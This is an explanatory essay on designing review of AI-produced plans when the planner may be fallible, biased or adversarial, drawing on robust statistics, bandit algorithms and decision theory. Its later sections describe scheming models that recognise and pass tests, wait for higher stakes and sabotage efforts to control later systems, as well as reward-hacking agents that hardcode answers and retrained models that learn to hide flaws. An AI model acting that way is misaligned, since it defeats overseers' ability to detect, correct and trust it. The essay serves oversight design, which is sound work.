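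The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believed that none of the models had been trained towards a seriously mistaken objective. They acknowledged that bias could dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing, as they may when training on human approval. Their method is poorly suited to detecting hidden goals. An adversary trying to make a clinic fail could vary the flaw from one plan to the next, and its errors would look incoherent even though its goal never changed. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

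Even if the findings hold for newer models, they don't show whether errors cluster in a reviewer's blind spots, because whether an error is erratic or systematic doesn't determine how hard it is to see.

| | The engineer usually notices | The engineer usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| The error varies between runs | The costs don't add up, by a different amount each time. | The flood level in the appendix is wrong by a different amount each time. |
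| The error repeats | The planner always leaves out the wheelchair ramp. | The planner always uses the outdated flood map. |

In the earlier example, 6.7% of cases had missed errors when the planner erred in 82% of obscure cases. That figure would be the same whether the planner gave the same wrong answer every time or a new one on each run. The covariance depends on where errors occur, so it does not measure incoherence, which depends on whether they repeat.

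The distinction is still useful for choosing a check. If the engineer runs the planner ten times and gets ten different flood levels, she knows something is wrong even if she can't calculate the right one. Averaging many runs reduced variance in Hägele and colleagues' experiments, but it didn't reduce bias, so it wouldn't correct an error caused by the outdated flood map.

### Clustering without intent

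Suppose the engineer measures a covariance of 5 percentage points. The planner may be choosing errors that she will miss, the obscure cases may be difficult for everyone, or she and the planner may have learned from the same sources. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had nothing to gain by failing together, yet they did so ten times as often as expected by chance.

Comparing planners can rule out some explanations. If a planner from another developer, which has never worked with this engineer, has about the same covariance, then difficulty or shared sources probably explain most of it. If only her usual planner has it, then something about that planner or its history with her is probably responsible. The second result wouldn't show intent, because retraining on the plans she approved could have the same effect.

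A low covariance doesn't rule out intent either. An adversary that planted one well-hidden flaw among 1,000 cases would raise the covariance by less than 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation in the planner's mistakes.

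## Mathematical models between random noise and a worst-case adversary

An engineer may never have enough evidence to tell what kind of planner she has. Statisticians and computer scientists have faced similar uncertainty about their data, and have built models in which some of the data is reliable and some isn't, then looked for methods that work on the mixture. The models don't specify why the bad data is bad, but they assume limits on how much can go wrong or on what stays hidden, and those limits often don't hold in plan review.

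### Contaminated data

In Peter Huber's contamination model, from 1964, a known share of the data can be anything at all:

observed data = (1 − ε) × honest source + ε × arbitrary source

Suppose a city has 100 cost estimates for a clinic. Ninety-five are honest and spread evenly between 9 and 11 million, and the other five are 1,000 million. The mean is about 59.5 million, but the median is about 10.05 million, barely above the 10 million median of the honest estimates. Raising the five bad estimates by any amount would increase the mean but leave the median unchanged.

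More data doesn't remove the remaining error. Suppose the engineer wants to know what share of riverside sites flood, and 5% of her records are arbitrary. If the true share is 50% and every bad record reports a flood, 52.5% of all records will report one (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05). If the true share is 55.3% and no bad record reports a flood, the figure is again 52.5%, so she can't tell the two cases apart however many records she has. The gap between the two true shares is ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the fraction of records that are arbitrary.

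*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives the same argument for bell curves. Any estimate of the centre can be wrong by an amount proportional to ε, and the median does about as well as possible. If the engineer knows only that the honest data has a limited spread, the unavoidable error is proportional to √ε, which is ten times as large as ε at 1% contamination.

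The problem is harder because plans contain many numbers. If the engineer takes the median of each of *d* budget lines separately, each median may be off by only a little, but the combined error can reach about ε√d. With 100 lines, that is ten times the error for one line. Five firms that skew every line slightly could cause this without submitting any figure that looks odd. Diakonikolas and Kane stress that in such data nobody can pick out the bad points one by one, even when together they shift the average a lot. Fast methods that keep the error from growing with *d* have existed only since 2016.

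This model best fits a planner that goes badly wrong in a small part of its work, such as the planner that was dangerous only on security plans. The limit on ε is the assumption most likely to fail, because the contaminated share rises as the firm takes on more security work. The median offers no protection once that share reaches one half.

Robust methods also protect a summary of the data, not each item in it. The city can ignore five absurd estimates when it wants a typical cost. But if the five errors are in parts of one clinic plan, those parts will be built with the errors in them.

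### Corruption chosen before or after seeing the data

Huber's adversary is *oblivious*, meaning it chooses its arbitrary source before anyone draws the data. An *adaptive* adversary sees the data before choosing what to corrupt. A planner that learned in training to understate flood levels is close to oblivious. One that reads the site records and the engineer's checklist before choosing which figure to get wrong is adaptive.

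*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how an adversary can have much more influence if it sees the data first. A fair coin is flipped 10,000 times, and a test passes only if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. The adversary can corrupt 1% of the flips. If it has to commit in advance, it can bias the coin slightly, but the test will still pass about 1% of the time. If it sees the flips first, it can make the test pass or fail by changing at most 50 of them.

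That test is unusually fragile. Blanc and colleagues proved that seeing the data gives an adversary almost no extra power against methods that use the data only through averages. They also proved that if the adversary can only add data, any method that withstands an oblivious adversary has a version that withstands an adaptive one. They conjectured that the same was true for other kinds of corruption. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proved it for every kind, provided the user can collect more data.

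The remedy is to collect a much larger sample, let the adversary corrupt it, and run the original method on a random subset. In the coin example, the adversary can still control the number of heads in the whole sample, but not in a subset it can't predict.

The larger sample may have to be very large. In the proof, its size grows with the fourth power of the original sample's size. For a method that needs 100 cases, an adversary that can only delete cases, and a tolerance of 0.1 in the probability of any outcome, the formula gives about 480 billion cases before constant factors. The true requirement could be far lower, but Blanc and Valiant show that some increase is unavoidable. For example, estimating how many different values a source can produce, out of *N* possible ones, takes roughly √N cases against oblivious deletions and roughly *N* against adaptive ones. When *N* is 10,000, those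 figures are 100 and 10,000 cases. They also report a later result that, for sources with infinitely many possible values, one task is solvable when an oblivious adversary adds data but not when an adaptive one does.

The kinds of changes an adversary can make to the data can matter more than whether it sees the data first. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) compares Huber's adversary, which only adds data and does so blindly, with one that sees the sample and replaces part of it. The unavoidable error is of order ε for both, but there is evidence that fast methods must do worse against the second, by a factor of about √log(1/ε). Since Blanc and Valiant's remedy keeps a fast method fast, the extra difficulty probably comes from the power to remove honest data rather than from seeing the sample.

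These results assume that the honest cases are independent draws from one source, and that assumption is their weak point when applied to plan review. The calculations in a clinic plan all come from one model, one brief and one flood map, so if the map is wrong, a random subset of them will be as wrong as the whole. The subset also has to be unpredictable, which it isn't if an engineer always checks the first page of each appendix.

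### Changes that only seem to help

*Semi-random models* start with a random problem and let an adversary modify it. In *Some Tools for Approximate 3-Coloring*, Blum studied networks that an adversary builds link by link, where each decision has a small chance of being reversed. Blum and Joel Spencer developed the idea in 1995. In 2001, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied a *monotone adversary*, which may make only changes that look helpful.

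Feige illustrates such models with the problem of splitting a network into two equal halves with as few links between them as possible. Suppose the true groups are the best split, and an adversary deletes a link between them. This lowers the true split's link count by one and any other split's by at most one, so the true split is still the best. It also stays the best if the adversary adds a link inside a group, so both kinds of change seem harmless.

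Moitra, Perry and Wein (2015), in *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?*, proved that they can nevertheless do harm. They studied a random network of *n* people in two hidden groups of about equal size. Two people in the same group are linked with probability a/n, and two people in different groups with the smaller probability b/n. The task is to sort people into groups better than guessing would. In a large random network, this is possible if

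(a − b)² > 2(a + b)

and impossible otherwise. With a = 5 and b = 1 it is possible, because 16 is more than 12. With a = 4 and b = 1 it isn't, because 9 is less than 10.

The monotone adversary sees the network and the groups. It may add any number of links within groups and delete any number between them. Moitra and colleagues showed that, for any average number of links above one, some networks just past the threshold can be sorted before these changes but not afterwards.

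The adversary looks for a person with exactly two links, both to people in the other group, and deletes those links. Each link wrongly suggests that the two people it joins belong to the same group, but the two errors cancel out, so the path correctly suggests that the people at its ends belong together. When a = 5 and b = 1, one link in six crosses between groups, so the ends of a two-link path match 72% of the time (26 in 36). If the adversary removes every path with two crossings, the figure falls to 71% (25 in 35). That loss is small, but near the threshold all the available evidence is needed. The methods that reach the threshold rely on long walks through the network, and the deletions break many of those walks.

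Another family of methods, semidefinite programming, treats the search for groups as an optimisation problem. It still works after any number of helpful changes, although the proof requires a signal stronger than the threshold. Moitra and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a model where an answer passes down a family tree, with occasional copying errors, and someone has to guess the original from the last generation. Counting every descendant's vote works best if the errors are random. *Recursive majority*, which takes a vote within each family and passes only the winner up a generation, needs a stronger signal but withstands an adversary that controls everything below a copying error.

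Suppose two of three branches copy the answer correctly and have 10 descendants each, while the third copies it incorrectly and the adversary gives it 1,000. Counting all descendants produces the wrong answer by 1,000 votes to 20, while recursive majority produces the right one by two branches to one. By the same logic, an engineer who finds 1,000 documents that all derive from one outdated flood map should count them as one source.

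A semi-random planner makes accidental errors, and something else then corrects some of them. Suppose the engineer has learned that arithmetic slips indicate a careless appendix, and the firm adds an AI system that corrects every slip. Each correction improves the plan, but she can no longer tell which appendices need close reading because her method relied on those slips. The model still requires the original errors to be independent and the corrections never to make anything worse. Neither assumption is safe if the correcting system shares the planner's gaps.

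### Doing well without knowing the environment

The models so far concern a single body of data. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, someone makes the same kind of choice again and again and learns along the way. Suppose the city picks one of *K* planners for each new plan. It sees how that plan scores, from 0 to 1, and never learns how the other planners would have scored. After *T* plans, its *regret* is

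regret = total score of the best single planner − total score of the planners it chose

In the random version, each planner's scores vary around a fixed average. In the adversarial version, the scores can follow any pattern, including one designed to mislead the city. The standard method is UCB1 for random scores and Exp3 for adversarial ones. *The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) introduced SAO, a single algorithm designed to do well in both versions without advance information about which one applies. *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) later introduced a better one.

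The table shows how regret grows with *T*, leaving out constant factors. Δ is the gap in average score between the best planner and the next best, and Δᵢ is the gap between the best planner and planner *i*.

| Method | Random scores | Adversarial scores |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | (K/Δ) log T | Up to T |
| Exp3 | At least √T in its original form | √(KT log K) |
| SAO | (K/Δ) (log T)² log K | √(KT) (log T)^1.5 log K |
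| Tsallis-INF | Sum of (log T)/Δᵢ over the worse planners | √(KT) |

Regret grows very slowly if the scores are random, and roughly with the square root of the number of plans if they aren't. In both cases, the average regret per plan shrinks towards zero, except when UCB1 is used against an adversary.

SAO starts by assuming that the scores are random. With two planners, it tries both until one looks clearly better, then mostly uses that one but occasionally returns to the other. After each plan, it checks whether the scores still look as random scores should. For example, the better planner should stay ahead, but not by much more than before. If a check fails, SAO switches permanently to a version of Exp3. The checks have to be strict enough that an adversary can't do much damage while passing them, but loose enough that random scores rarely fail. Bubeck and Slivkins found it surprising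 that both were possible, and called their algorithm a proof of concept.

Tsallis-INF uses the same rule whether the scores are random or adversarial. It estimates how far each planner's total score has fallen behind, and chooses each planner with a probability roughly inversely proportional to the square of that shortfall. If the scores are random, a planner whose average score is Δ below the best planner's will be about Δt behind after *t* plans. With the algorithm's settings, its chance of selection is then about 1/(Δ²t). Each such choice loses Δ on average, so the expected loss on plan *t* is about 1/(Δt), and summing over *T* plans gives about (log T)/Δ. The adversarial guarantee, a total expected loss of at most 4√(KT) + 1 with *K* planners, doesn't depend on the scores being random.

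Suppose there are two planners with a gap of 0.1. Over a million plans, the guarantees limit regret to about 750 if the scores are random and about 5,660 if they aren't. Over 10,000 plans, the limits are nearly the same, at 545 and 567. By these formulas, random scores lower the limit substantially only in very long runs.

The guarantees are also for *pseudo-regret*, which compares averages over many possible runs, so gains in some runs can offset large losses in others. Zimmert and Seldin cite proofs that no method can combine the best guarantee for the random setting with the best one for the adversarial setting if the adversarial guarantee must hold with high probability. It is also impossible for a method to be optimal in both settings when the task is to experiment for a while and then name the best option. A city that runs a trial and then signs a long contract with one planner faces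 this task.

### Limited corruption

A planner may behave randomly most of the time and misleadingly some of the time. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) models this by letting an adversary alter random scores. The total corruption, *C*, is the largest change the adversary makes to any planner's score on each plan, summed over all plans. The learner doesn't know *C*.

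Their examples include fake restaurant reviews by competitors and construction next door that temporarily makes a restaurant less pleasant. Only the first is malicious, but the model distinguishes between them solely by how much they change the scores.

Standard methods for random scores are vulnerable because they discard options after a few early observations. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) describes how a small amount of corruption can make these methods permanently eliminate the best option. Lykouris and colleagues run several layers of the same method in parallel. The fast layers produce rough results early, and the slow ones can overrule them by eliminating options. The slow layers are robust because the learner uses them rarely and at random, so a layer used for one plan in 100 receives, on average, a hundredth of the corruption. The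 random subset serves the same purpose here as in Blanc and Valiant's proof.

Up to logarithmic factors, their pseudo-regret is

sum over the worse planners of (K × C + log T)/Δᵢ

This regret bound is almost as good as UCB1's when *C* is zero, and it rises in proportion to *C*. They proved that any method with the best guarantee for random rewards can suffer regret roughly proportional to *C*, with a probability that doesn't shrink as *T* grows.

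Zimmert and Seldin's bound for the same setting grows only with the square root of *C* once *C* is large. This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to the regret of actual runs rather than to pseudo-regret. In the example with a million plans and a gap of 0.1, a total corruption of 500 raises Zimmert and Seldin's bound from about 750 to about 1,720, and four times as much corruption roughly doubles it again. Other researchers have extended the model to comparisons between pairs of options and to several learners working together, according to *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025).

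This model suits a planner that is usually only fallible but sometimes games its score, like the coding agents that hardcoded a few answers. The same arithmetic could apply to choosing among ways to review plans. One of the model's two weak points is that *C* must stay small compared with *T*. If 6% of plans contain a hidden flaw that turns a score of 0 into a score of 1, the corruption over a million plans is 60,000, and the guarantee for limited corruption is useless.

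More seriously, all these bandit methods assume that outcomes are visible, so they calculate regret from the score the learner observes, even if an adversary has altered it. In plan review, that score is usually the engineer's own verdict, which favours a planner whose flaws she misses over one with just as many flaws that she catches. Every method in the table that works as intended will learn to prefer the first planner too, with low regret.

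## Designing review without knowing the kind of planner

Bandit algorithms don't need prior knowledge of their environment, but they learn from scores, and an engineer will score a planner too highly if she misses its flaws. She can instead estimate how much each way of reviewing would lose against each kind of planner, and compare them before she uses any.

### One table and two rules

Suppose a city can review its clinic plans in three ways. *Sampling* means checking randomly chosen items. *Full worst-case review* means assuming the planner is hostile and redoing every important calculation from outside data. The *mixture* means sampling most of the plan and redoing only the few calculations that lives depend on. The table shows invented losses in thousands of dollars per plan. Each figure combines the cost of the review with the expected damage from flaws it misses.

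| Loss | Scattered flaws | Clustered flaws | Deliberately placed flaws | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 10 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Full worst-case review | 35 | 38 | 45 | 45 |
| Mixture | 15 | 28 | 55 | 55 |

An engineer who wants to limit the worst loss will choose full review, which never loses more than 45. She might instead look at *regret*, here how much more a method loses than the best method against the same planner.

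| Regret | Scattered flaws | Clustered flaws | Deliberately placed flaws | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0 | 12 | 45 | 45 |
| Full worst-case review | 25 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Mixture | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

By this rule she will choose the mixture, which is never more than 10 worse than the best method.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, study both rules for infrastructure projects, where it is often hard to put probabilities on the future. For example, nobody has a good way to estimate how likely British homes are to switch to hydrogen heating. Anderson and Zachary point out that if a rule minimizes the worst loss, one disastrous scenario can determine the choice, even if the options differ little in that scenario. In the city's table, only the column for placed flaws affects the result under this rule. Full review would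 still be chosen if its loss were 44 against both of the other kinds of planner.

Regret avoids that problem, and in a simple simulation with random losses it led to slightly better decisions on average (a loss of 0.329, compared with 0.343). But adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone proposes a forensic search for sabotage that loses 60 against scattered flaws, 70 against clustered ones and only 25 against placed ones. Its worst regret is 50, so the engineer won't pick it. However, it lowers the best possible loss against placed flaws from 45 to 25, which raises the mixture's worst regret to 30. Full review's worst regret is still 25, so the engineer now picks full review. A consultant who sells full reviews could therefore get one chosen by adding such an option to the list.

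Herman Chernoff raised this objection to the regret rule in 1954. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) replies that if the rule picks a single option, no other option is at least as good in every case and better in some. That is reassuring about the option it picks, but it doesn't stop the consultant. The city would do well to decide which options are serious before it calculates any regrets.

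### Using rough probabilities

The engineer may be willing to say something about how likely each kind of planner is. Full review loses 20 more than the mixture against scattered flaws, 10 more against clustered flaws and 10 less against placed flaws. It therefore has the lower expected loss only if

P(placed) > P(clustered) + 2 × P(scattered)

The three probabilities add up to 1, so full review is justified only if placed flaws are more likely than the other two kinds together. If scattered flaws have a probability of 20%, placed flaws need more than 60%. An engineer who thinks her planner is probably not an adversary can therefore rule out full review without a more precise estimate. She can also rule out sampling unless she is fairly confident that the flaws are scattered, because even if placed flaws were impossible, scattered flaws would have to be 2.4 times as likely as clustered ones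 to justify it.

Anderson and Zachary also describe a compromise for people who can rank scenarios but not put numbers on them. For each option, they find the highest expected loss under any probabilities that fit the ranking, then choose the option for which that loss is lowest. Suppose the engineer is sure only that placed flaws are at most half as likely as clustered ones. The highest expected loss is then 37 for the mixture and about 40 for full review, so even a very cautious engineer would choose the mixture.

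In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) defends this general approach for public policy. He argues that people can choose a policy sensibly without accepting one of several theories that the evidence can't distinguish. He calls contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions "dueling certitudes", a term that fits many arguments about whether AI systems are honest or hostile.

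Choosing the fallible picture because it is simpler would lead the city to use sampling, which has the largest worst-case regret of the three methods in its table. Manski knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and asks whether choosing the simplest one leads to good decisions.

### What it is worth to settle the question

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the flaws are scattered, a 40% chance that they are clustered and a 10% chance that the planner places them. The mixture then has the lowest expected loss, at 24.2. If she could always learn the planner's kind and choose the best method for it, her expected loss would be 20.7 (0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 28 + 0.1 × 45). Knowing the planner's kind for certain is therefore worth 3.5, or $3,500 per plan.

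With these losses, the answer is worth at most about $8,300 per plan, whatever the probabilities. If an investigation costs $200,000 and the city will use the planner for only 20 plans, the investigation costs $10,000 per plan, which is more than the answer is worth. Over 100 plans, it costs $2,000 per plan and is worthwhile, provided the answer is reliable and the planner doesn't change.

Partial answers are worth less. Learning only whether the planner is an adversary would be worth $1,000 per plan, although that is the more alarming question. Learning only whether its flaws are scattered would be worth $2,500, because there is a good chance that the city could then switch to cheap sampling.

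An unreliable test for adversarial planners may be worth nothing. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 80% of adversaries and 10% of other planners. After an alarm, the probability of an adversary rises from 10% to 47%, which is still too low to justify full review. The mixture therefore remains the best choice whether or not there is an alarm. The engineer would do the same thing whatever the test showed, so she has no reason to run it.

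Higher stakes can change this. If placed flaws did more damage, sampling might lose 200 against them and the mixture 105, while full review still lost 45. In that case she should switch to full review after an alarm, and the same test would be worth $3,400 per plan.

These calculations all treat the planner's kind as fixed. Anderson and Zachary make the same assumption about their scenarios, although they acknowledge that some decisions make a particular future more likely. Review can also change the planner's kind, so a city's answer about the kind can go out of date partly because the city acted on it. A city that samples because flaws are scattered, and then retrains the planner on what it finds, may end up with clustered flaws and lose 40 per plan instead of the 10 it expected.

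### Measures that help against every kind

Some measures are useful whichever kind of planner the city has, though none is equally useful against all of them.

The engineer can check important figures against evidence the planner didn't supply. If she gets the river records directly from the agency that keeps them, they will expose a careless error, a bias from training or a planted figure equally well. But they won't help if they contain the same mistake as the planner's flood map. This check takes skilled time, which is why the mixture involves reworking only a few figures.

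Developers can similarly keep some of their best checks out of training and use them only to evaluate the model. Redwood Research recommends this for noticing reward hacking, and warns that a developer who trains on every good check loses the ability to notice it. The drawback is that the model never learns from these checks, which may be the developer's most accurate.

Random audits examine a few whole plans in much more depth than usual. The city should choose the plans by lot after the planner has submitted its work, so that the planner can't treat the audited plans differently. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and always finds any flaw, and the city audits one plan in ten, at an average cost of $2,000 per plan. If ten plans contain flaws, there is a 65% chance that an audit will catch at least one of them. The chance of catching a single planted flaw is only 10%. Audits are therefore much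 better at exposing a repeated fault, whatever its cause, than at stopping one act of sabotage. They also supply the data on missed errors needed to estimate covariance. Most of the money is spent auditing sound plans, so a city under pressure to save may cut the audits after a run of good results.

The city can also set its acceptance criteria before it sees a plan, much as a journal does with a registered report. It might require the clinic's floor to be at least half a metre above the highest flood in the river records. The planner then can't use a persuasive appendix to get the engineer to lower the standard, whether or not it wrote the appendix sincerely. Fixed criteria are inflexible, though. A badly worded rule about the ground floor might exclude a safe clinic built on stilts with a car park underneath. If the city allows exceptions, it needs someone other than the engineer to approve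 them, because otherwise the same appendix could persuade the engineer to waive the rule. A plan can still pass with a flaw that the criteria don't cover.

Building in stages limits the damage from a flaw that review has missed. Suppose a $1 million clinic has four equal stages, and a pause for inspection after the first adds $20,000. A flaw that shows up at the pause wastes $250,000 instead of the full $1 million, so the pause is worth its cost if more than about 2.7% of plans contain such a flaw. But a floor built too low may not cause trouble until the next flood, and raising it is expensive once the concrete is poured, so the engineer should check the flood level before then. Staging is weakest against flaws placed deliberately, because an adversary could choose one that stays hidden until the last stage.

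### Planners that respond to the test itself

These measures reduce the need to know the planner's kind, but they don't remove it. Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Scheming AIs* that schemers, unlike other misaligned models, try to stop people from discovering what they want, so they try to pass any test, whatever it measures.

His example is a model trained to help with scientific research that has learned to follow its own curiosity, even when this means being harmful or dishonest. Suppose it cares only about the current *episode*, the stretch of behaviour over which training directly pushes it to do well. If developers give it a chance to satisfy its curiosity dishonestly, it will do so, even if it knows that they will penalise it and change its goals afterwards. Unlike this model, one that wants to follow its curiosity for all time has a reason to hide its goal. It may reason that people will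 shut it down or retrain it if it gives itself away, and so behave well until the test is over.

An honest test like the one described earlier can expose a model that wants a high score, but Carlsmith points out that developers don't know what to offer a schemer. Even if they guess correctly, it may prefer to wait for a better opportunity. Tricking it into thinking it can safely misbehave could also fail, because a capable model might recognise the trap. In principle, it could wait to misbehave until it saw information that people can't yet produce, such as the factors of a certain very large number.

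Repeated tests can therefore mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner has a 75% chance of being sound, a 20% chance of having an ordinary fault that shows up in half of all tests, and a 5% chance of being a schemer that recognises every test and passes it. After ten clean tests, the chance of an ordinary fault falls to about 0.02%. The chance of a schemer rises slightly, to about 6%, because the tests have almost ruled out an ordinary fault.

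Carlsmith also thinks the difference affects the flaws themselves. He compares software written to impress a supervisor who knows nothing about programming with software written to embezzle money without that supervisor noticing. A weak reviewer may miss the flaws in both, but the flaws in the second serve a plan to do harm. He is particularly concerned about *early undermining*, in which an AI system that can't yet escape human control sabotages people's efforts to control later systems.

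His argument is mostly theoretical and assumes that models pursue goals in a fairly organised way. He says he would much rather have experiments. He also expects many models to have mixed motives, so he would ask whether a model is enough of a schemer to behave in these dangerous ways, not whether it schemes at all. A cautious schemer might never risk planting a flaw while people are watching closely. Strong review would then be preventing planted flaws without ever catching one, and a city that relaxed it after years of clean results would be removing the protection that produced them.

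### Work that only looks good

If schemers are the hardest planners to review, designing every review for a schemer should also stop a planner that only wants a high score, but it wouldn't make that planner's work any better. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Alex Mallen makes this point about methods for controlling AI systems, which usually assume the worst about a system's motives.

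A planner aiming for a high score will try to do well only where someone might check. Mallen compares the result to a Potemkin village, with an impressive front and little behind it. The clinic's plan might have clear drawings, a consistent budget and a long hydrology appendix that cites all the right methods but contains a careless flood estimate. An adversary might have put the same wrong figure there as sabotage, but this planner wrote it because a better one would not have raised its score.

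In the city's table, full review loses only 38 against clustered flaws because it redoes the important calculations. A worst-case review that concentrated on blocking hostile actions might do much less about careless work. If its loss against clustered flaws were 60, the mixture would have the smallest worst loss (55) as well as the smallest worst regret. The most suspicious review therefore isn't necessarily the most cautious choice.

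Mallen worries most about research on AI safety. People can often run an experiment to check whether a new training method makes a model more capable, but it is much harder to check whether a safety strategy will work. Careless work by AIs could therefore speed up the development of powerful systems more than it improves their safety.

Mallen suggests two remedies. Developers can reward something closer to what they want, especially late in training, and they can tell the model truthfully what its graders will look for. A planner that aims for a high score may adapt quickly, because it only has to learn what now counts. The city could tell its planner that a hydrologist will recalculate every flood level, and the main cost would be paying the hydrologist. The city has to follow through, since Mallen expects capable models to eventually find out if people lie to them about rewards.

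Poor work of this kind can have other causes. A planner may try hard but never have had useful feedback on flood estimates, or it may put little effort into anything that is hard to check. More accurate feedback would probably help in both cases, but telling the first planner about the hydrologist wouldn't teach it to estimate floods. Mallen calls his analysis speculative and doesn't estimate how common each cause is.

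### Four decisions that depend on the kind

Learning the planner's kind was worth only a few thousand dollars per plan when the city was choosing how to review clinics, but it can be worth much more for other decisions.

| Decision | If flaws are scattered | If flaws are clustered | If the planner places them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on its disclosures | Yes, as a guide to where to look | Only for flaws it can recognise | No, because it chooses what to reveal |
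| Extrapolate from a clean record to higher stakes | Yes, if the work is similar | Only if someone else has checked the blind spots | No, because it may be waiting |
| Count agreement between copies | Yes, if errors vary between runs | Not if the copies share the cause of the error | No, because the copies may share an aim |
| Retrain on caught flaws | Yes | Only with a separate check on the flaws reviewers miss | Not without a way to tell whether it has learned to hide them |

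A planner's admission of a flaw deserves more trust than its silence. If the planner reports that it skipped the soil survey, the engineer can check, and she loses little if the report is wrong. In Ghosh's tests, agents that had cheated disclosed it every time he asked. But a planner that reports no problems may have none, or it may have failed to recognise them or decided to hide them. An adversarial planner could also use admissions to waste her time, by reporting a hundred trivial doubts. And if the city rejects every plan that admits a weakness, a planner that wants approval will learn to stop admitting them. Mallen suggests letting models reveal such motives without punishment.

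A clean record can be good evidence about a fallible planner. If 3% of its plans had serious flaws, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in 100 plans, assuming that the reviewers could recognise them. But if all 100 plans were for clinics, the record is weak evidence about a plan for a dam. Manski uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for extending a result to new cases by relying on assumptions one can't defend. The problem is worse with a schemer, because it may have been waiting for higher stakes. Mallen adds that a planner's motives might change while it is in use, for example if one copy picks up an ambitious goal and passes it on through shared notes.

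Suppose the city could save $50,000 by using its planner for a dam, but would lose $1 million if the planner placed a flaw in it. If there were a 10% chance that the planner was an adversary, the city would lose $55,000 on average by using it, so it should decline. Knowing for certain whether the planner was an adversary would be worth $45,000, since nine times out of ten the city could go ahead and save the $50,000. The test that was worthless for choosing a review method would be worth $20,500 here if it really caught 80% of adversaries, but nothing if it caught fewer than about 60%. Carlsmith's argument gives reason to doubt any such catch rate, because an adversary that recognised the test would pass it.

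Agreement between copies of a planner is weak evidence that a plan is correct if the copies share errors, as separately written programs and AI judges often do. The engineer should therefore find out how much the planner's answers vary between runs before she treats them as independent evidence.

An objection from a copy of the planner is more useful than the absence of one. Redwood Research argues that a copy that cares only about its own reward would have no reason to protect the planner, and would report bad behaviour if it expected a reward for doing so. But it can't expect that reward when the behaviour is too subtle for people to confirm. A copy that wants to remain in use has a reason not to object, since exposing the planner could lead the city to stop using both of them. The engineer can therefore investigate any objection without knowing which kind of planner she has, but she can't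 treat the absence of objections as approval.

Retraining a planner on caught flaws is the hardest decision to reverse. Planners learn from ordinary mistakes this way, and a city that refused to retrain them would keep seeing the same errors. But under the behavioral selection model, retraining may remove the flaws without removing their cause. Carlsmith and Mallen both warn that a retrained model may only learn to misbehave less noticeably.

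The city could retrain the planner on the flaws that ordinary review catches and keep the results of its random audits out of the training data. If reviewers then find 90% fewer flaws but the audits find almost as many as before, retraining has mainly made the flaws harder to see. The audits can show this only as long as nobody trains the planner on their results, so the city would have to exclude some of the most serious flaws it knows about from training.
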